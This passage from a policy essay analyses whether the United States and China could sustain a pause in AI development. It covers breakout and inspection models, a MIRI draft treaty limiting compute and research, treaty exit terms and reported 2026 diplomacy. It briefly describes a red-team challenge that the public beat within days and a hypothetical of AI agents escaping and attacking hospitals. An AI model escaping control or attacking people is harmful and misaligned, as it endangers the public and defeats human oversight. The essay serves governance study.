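Following the AI Futures Project, he assumes that the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. These assumptions imply that about 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to close the rest of the gap with its own, slower research.

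A simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research has a constant speed, shows how much this matters. The follower's lag has to be multiplied by

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

to give its catch-up time, where *u* is the progress it gets from the leader for each unit it makes itself. If it learns nothing from the leader, the multiplier is 1. If *u* is 3.9, the multiplier is 2, and a six-month lag becomes a year.

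If both countries agreed to pause for 36 months, their capabilities would stay where they are but their compute would keep growing, so a secret programme would go faster the later it began. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it started such a programme at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. The leader would then have less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

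Inspectors can deter a breakout even if they might not discover it. In Gan's example, each country assigns a value of 2.5 to a pause that both keep, 1.0 to a race and 3.2 to a breakout that succeeds. If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the other country resumes development and both return to racing. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of discovery within the response window. Once *p* reaches about 32%, cheating is worth no more than complying.

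As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32%. The table measures their effort by how many times a month, on average, they would discover a breakout if one were under way.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
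| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay the inspectors. Racing and paying the inspectors are worth the same at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months.

Changing the terms of the agreement changes this date:

| Terms | Window needed | How long both prefer to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 6.9 months | To month 18.9 |
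| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader, with verification | 5.4 months | To month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | At least to month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 8.9 months | To month 10.9 |

Shared safety research makes a pause that both countries keep less likely to end in catastrophe. Complying is then worth more, so they are less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for inspections. Cheaper monitoring lets them pay for more of it. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when the game stops applying because a follower that broke out later could not overtake before the pause was due to end. If it costs twice as much, even the 12-month window at the start is too short to sustain cooperation.

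These dates are illustrative, since Gan says he had no evidence to guide his choice of how much countries value survival and control. If countries instead expected the risks in his own takeoff model, where racing brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to resume development after discovering a breakout. Its threat to resume would become credible only after six months of safety research, and the pause would be stable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk were 28%, countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would last 0.1 months.

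Many governments would also want more than a 32% chance of discovering a breakout, since that leaves a 68% chance that it succeeds. To reduce the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to pay more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, both countries race if each expects the other to.

The most doubtful assumption may be the definition of success. A follower that broke out at the start of the pause would overtake the halted leader after a year, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first if it restarted on schedule. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

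The more alike the countries are, the harder a pause is to keep. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the basic cost of monitoring, the pause could never begin. If the follower had only a quarter of the leader's compute and learned nothing from the leader, it would have to be at least 4.9 months behind for a pause to begin. If the real gap is now closer to three months, there may be too little time in either case.

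This is an argument for export controls and better security. In Gan's example, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises that to 14.9 months, and slowing its own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. But the game that Roussel and colleagues describe suggests that the further behind China falls, the more reason it has to refuse a pause and gamble.

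### When only one country slows down

A country that slows down alone can make the world less safe. The table shows the chance, in Gan's model, of a catastrophe in either country when the follower races at full speed.

| What the leader does | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If the follower goes on to finish too |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
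| Spends 5% of its compute on stronger models and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Caps the monthly risk of catastrophe | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The cap and the rule about older models both make the leader safer if it has no foreign rival, but they raise the global risk if it has one. They slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, which leaves the world with two very dangerous programmes instead of one. A pause at the start avoids this because both countries' systems are still relatively weak.

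However, the 12-month pause uses up the leader's head start, so the leader has to resume just as the follower catches up. The low figure of 29% also depends on whether the leader, once it finishes, can end the danger from the follower's AI. If it can't, the pause achieves little, because the follower completes its own takeoff with less safety knowledge.

A joint 12-month pause reduces the risk only slightly more, to 27%. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. After a joint 24-month pause, the risk is 7%, or 79% if the follower finishes its own takeoff. An agreement that covers safety research as well as speed is therefore much more valuable than one that covers speed alone.

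### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that could stop the development of superintelligence for decades. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council, which could later admit other powerful states.

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are severe. Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times higher, and DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone could download in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

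Verification would begin with chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep the equivalent of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to look for existing chips. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines until engineers could build reliable monitoring into the chips.

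Scher and colleagues argue that limiting computation is not enough, because better methods cut the computation needed to train an equally capable model about threefold a year. At that rate, in just over four years, a training run small enough to escape monitoring could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today. A single invention can also save years of work. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

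The draft would therefore also ban research on more capable general AI. Its supporters think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. Enforcing it would still be much harder than counting chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper, without the building and power supply that a data centre needs.

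Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They think a race is worse because it could put perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their argument is serious, but they compare a treaty that works as intended with a race that goes badly. If the treaty failed, the surveillance could remain while the race continued.

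Compliance by the two leading countries would not be enough, because without enforcement elsewhere a third country would probably reach the same level within a couple of years. The coalition would restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement and could impose sanctions on them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members might disrupt its work by other means. Countries without a seat on the council would have to obey rules largely written by two governments.

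Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence but would not pause until 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts. They would restart in 2040. During the pause, they would declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, train AI only in audited facilities and make their research transparent.

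This schedule would give inspectors six years to practise before the pause and give researchers very capable AI to study during it. Scher and colleagues want the pause to start earlier, before AI can automate AI research. Once such systems exist, a country can use them to find better methods without a large training run, so inspectors have to watch how people run models as well as how they train them.

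A five-year pause is also far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's basic example. Plan A would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or verified safety research to last that long. Slower growth in compute would help too. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would last only to month 10.9. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft tracks new chips but lets factories keep making them, so growth in compute would gradually weaken it too.

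### How would the agreement end?

Finke examined eight international agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit terms concern a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Terms that let members leave a treaty have caused trouble. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other members do not recognise its withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, let any member end it with two years' notice, and Japan eventually did.

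Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The members would need to be free to resume before the data centre is finished, and the fastest such facility so far took about four months to build. A longer notice period would give members more warning of one another's plans, but it might let the outsider overtake them all. Even four months could be too long if construction gets faster.

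He would have the agreement end after five years. In that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit on training. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end.

Ending a pause when a panel of experts judges AI safe could be more reliable than ending it on a fixed date, but governments may refuse to let the panel decide for them. Even a specific test can mislead. In one project that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them could make it produce harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Waiting for a period without accidents would also be risky, because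 someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident.

Whether the two countries could keep to a pause depends largely on what happens if the talks fail. Under Finke's proposal, a country that wants to race can refuse every condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which favours any country that wants the pause to last. Negotiators would have to settle which rule applies before the pause began, when neither side knew which would suit it better.

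### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety, but not about slowing down. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November.

The channel, often compared to the nuclear hotline, could help after an accident. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also would not help verify a pause, because a country that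 had secretly resumed development would not report itself.

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

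At the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). According to Bessent, they did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

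That agreement concerns one of the most important transition decisions, and the two leaders made it without pausing anything. But its scope is unclear. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in any military decision the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous in major military actions. The second statement could allow machines to take minor actions alone. He also did not explain how either country could check that the other was complying. This would be harder than counting missiles, because inspectors cannot easily tell whether an officer is making a decision or just approving what a computer recommends.

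Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this will see a large advantage in winning, which makes a pause harder to reach in the game that Roussel and colleagues describe. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

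Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The proposal could give countries other than the United States and China a say, but disclosure and oversight do not by themselves limit how fast anyone develops AI.

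Scher and colleagues would also begin with modest steps, because they accept that governments are not yet willing to sign their full treaty. Countries would first build confidence and share information, then add restrictions as political support grew. The first stage could include the hotline and the exchange of testing methods. Letting foreign inspectors count chips would be a far bigger step, and neither government has announced that it will allow this.
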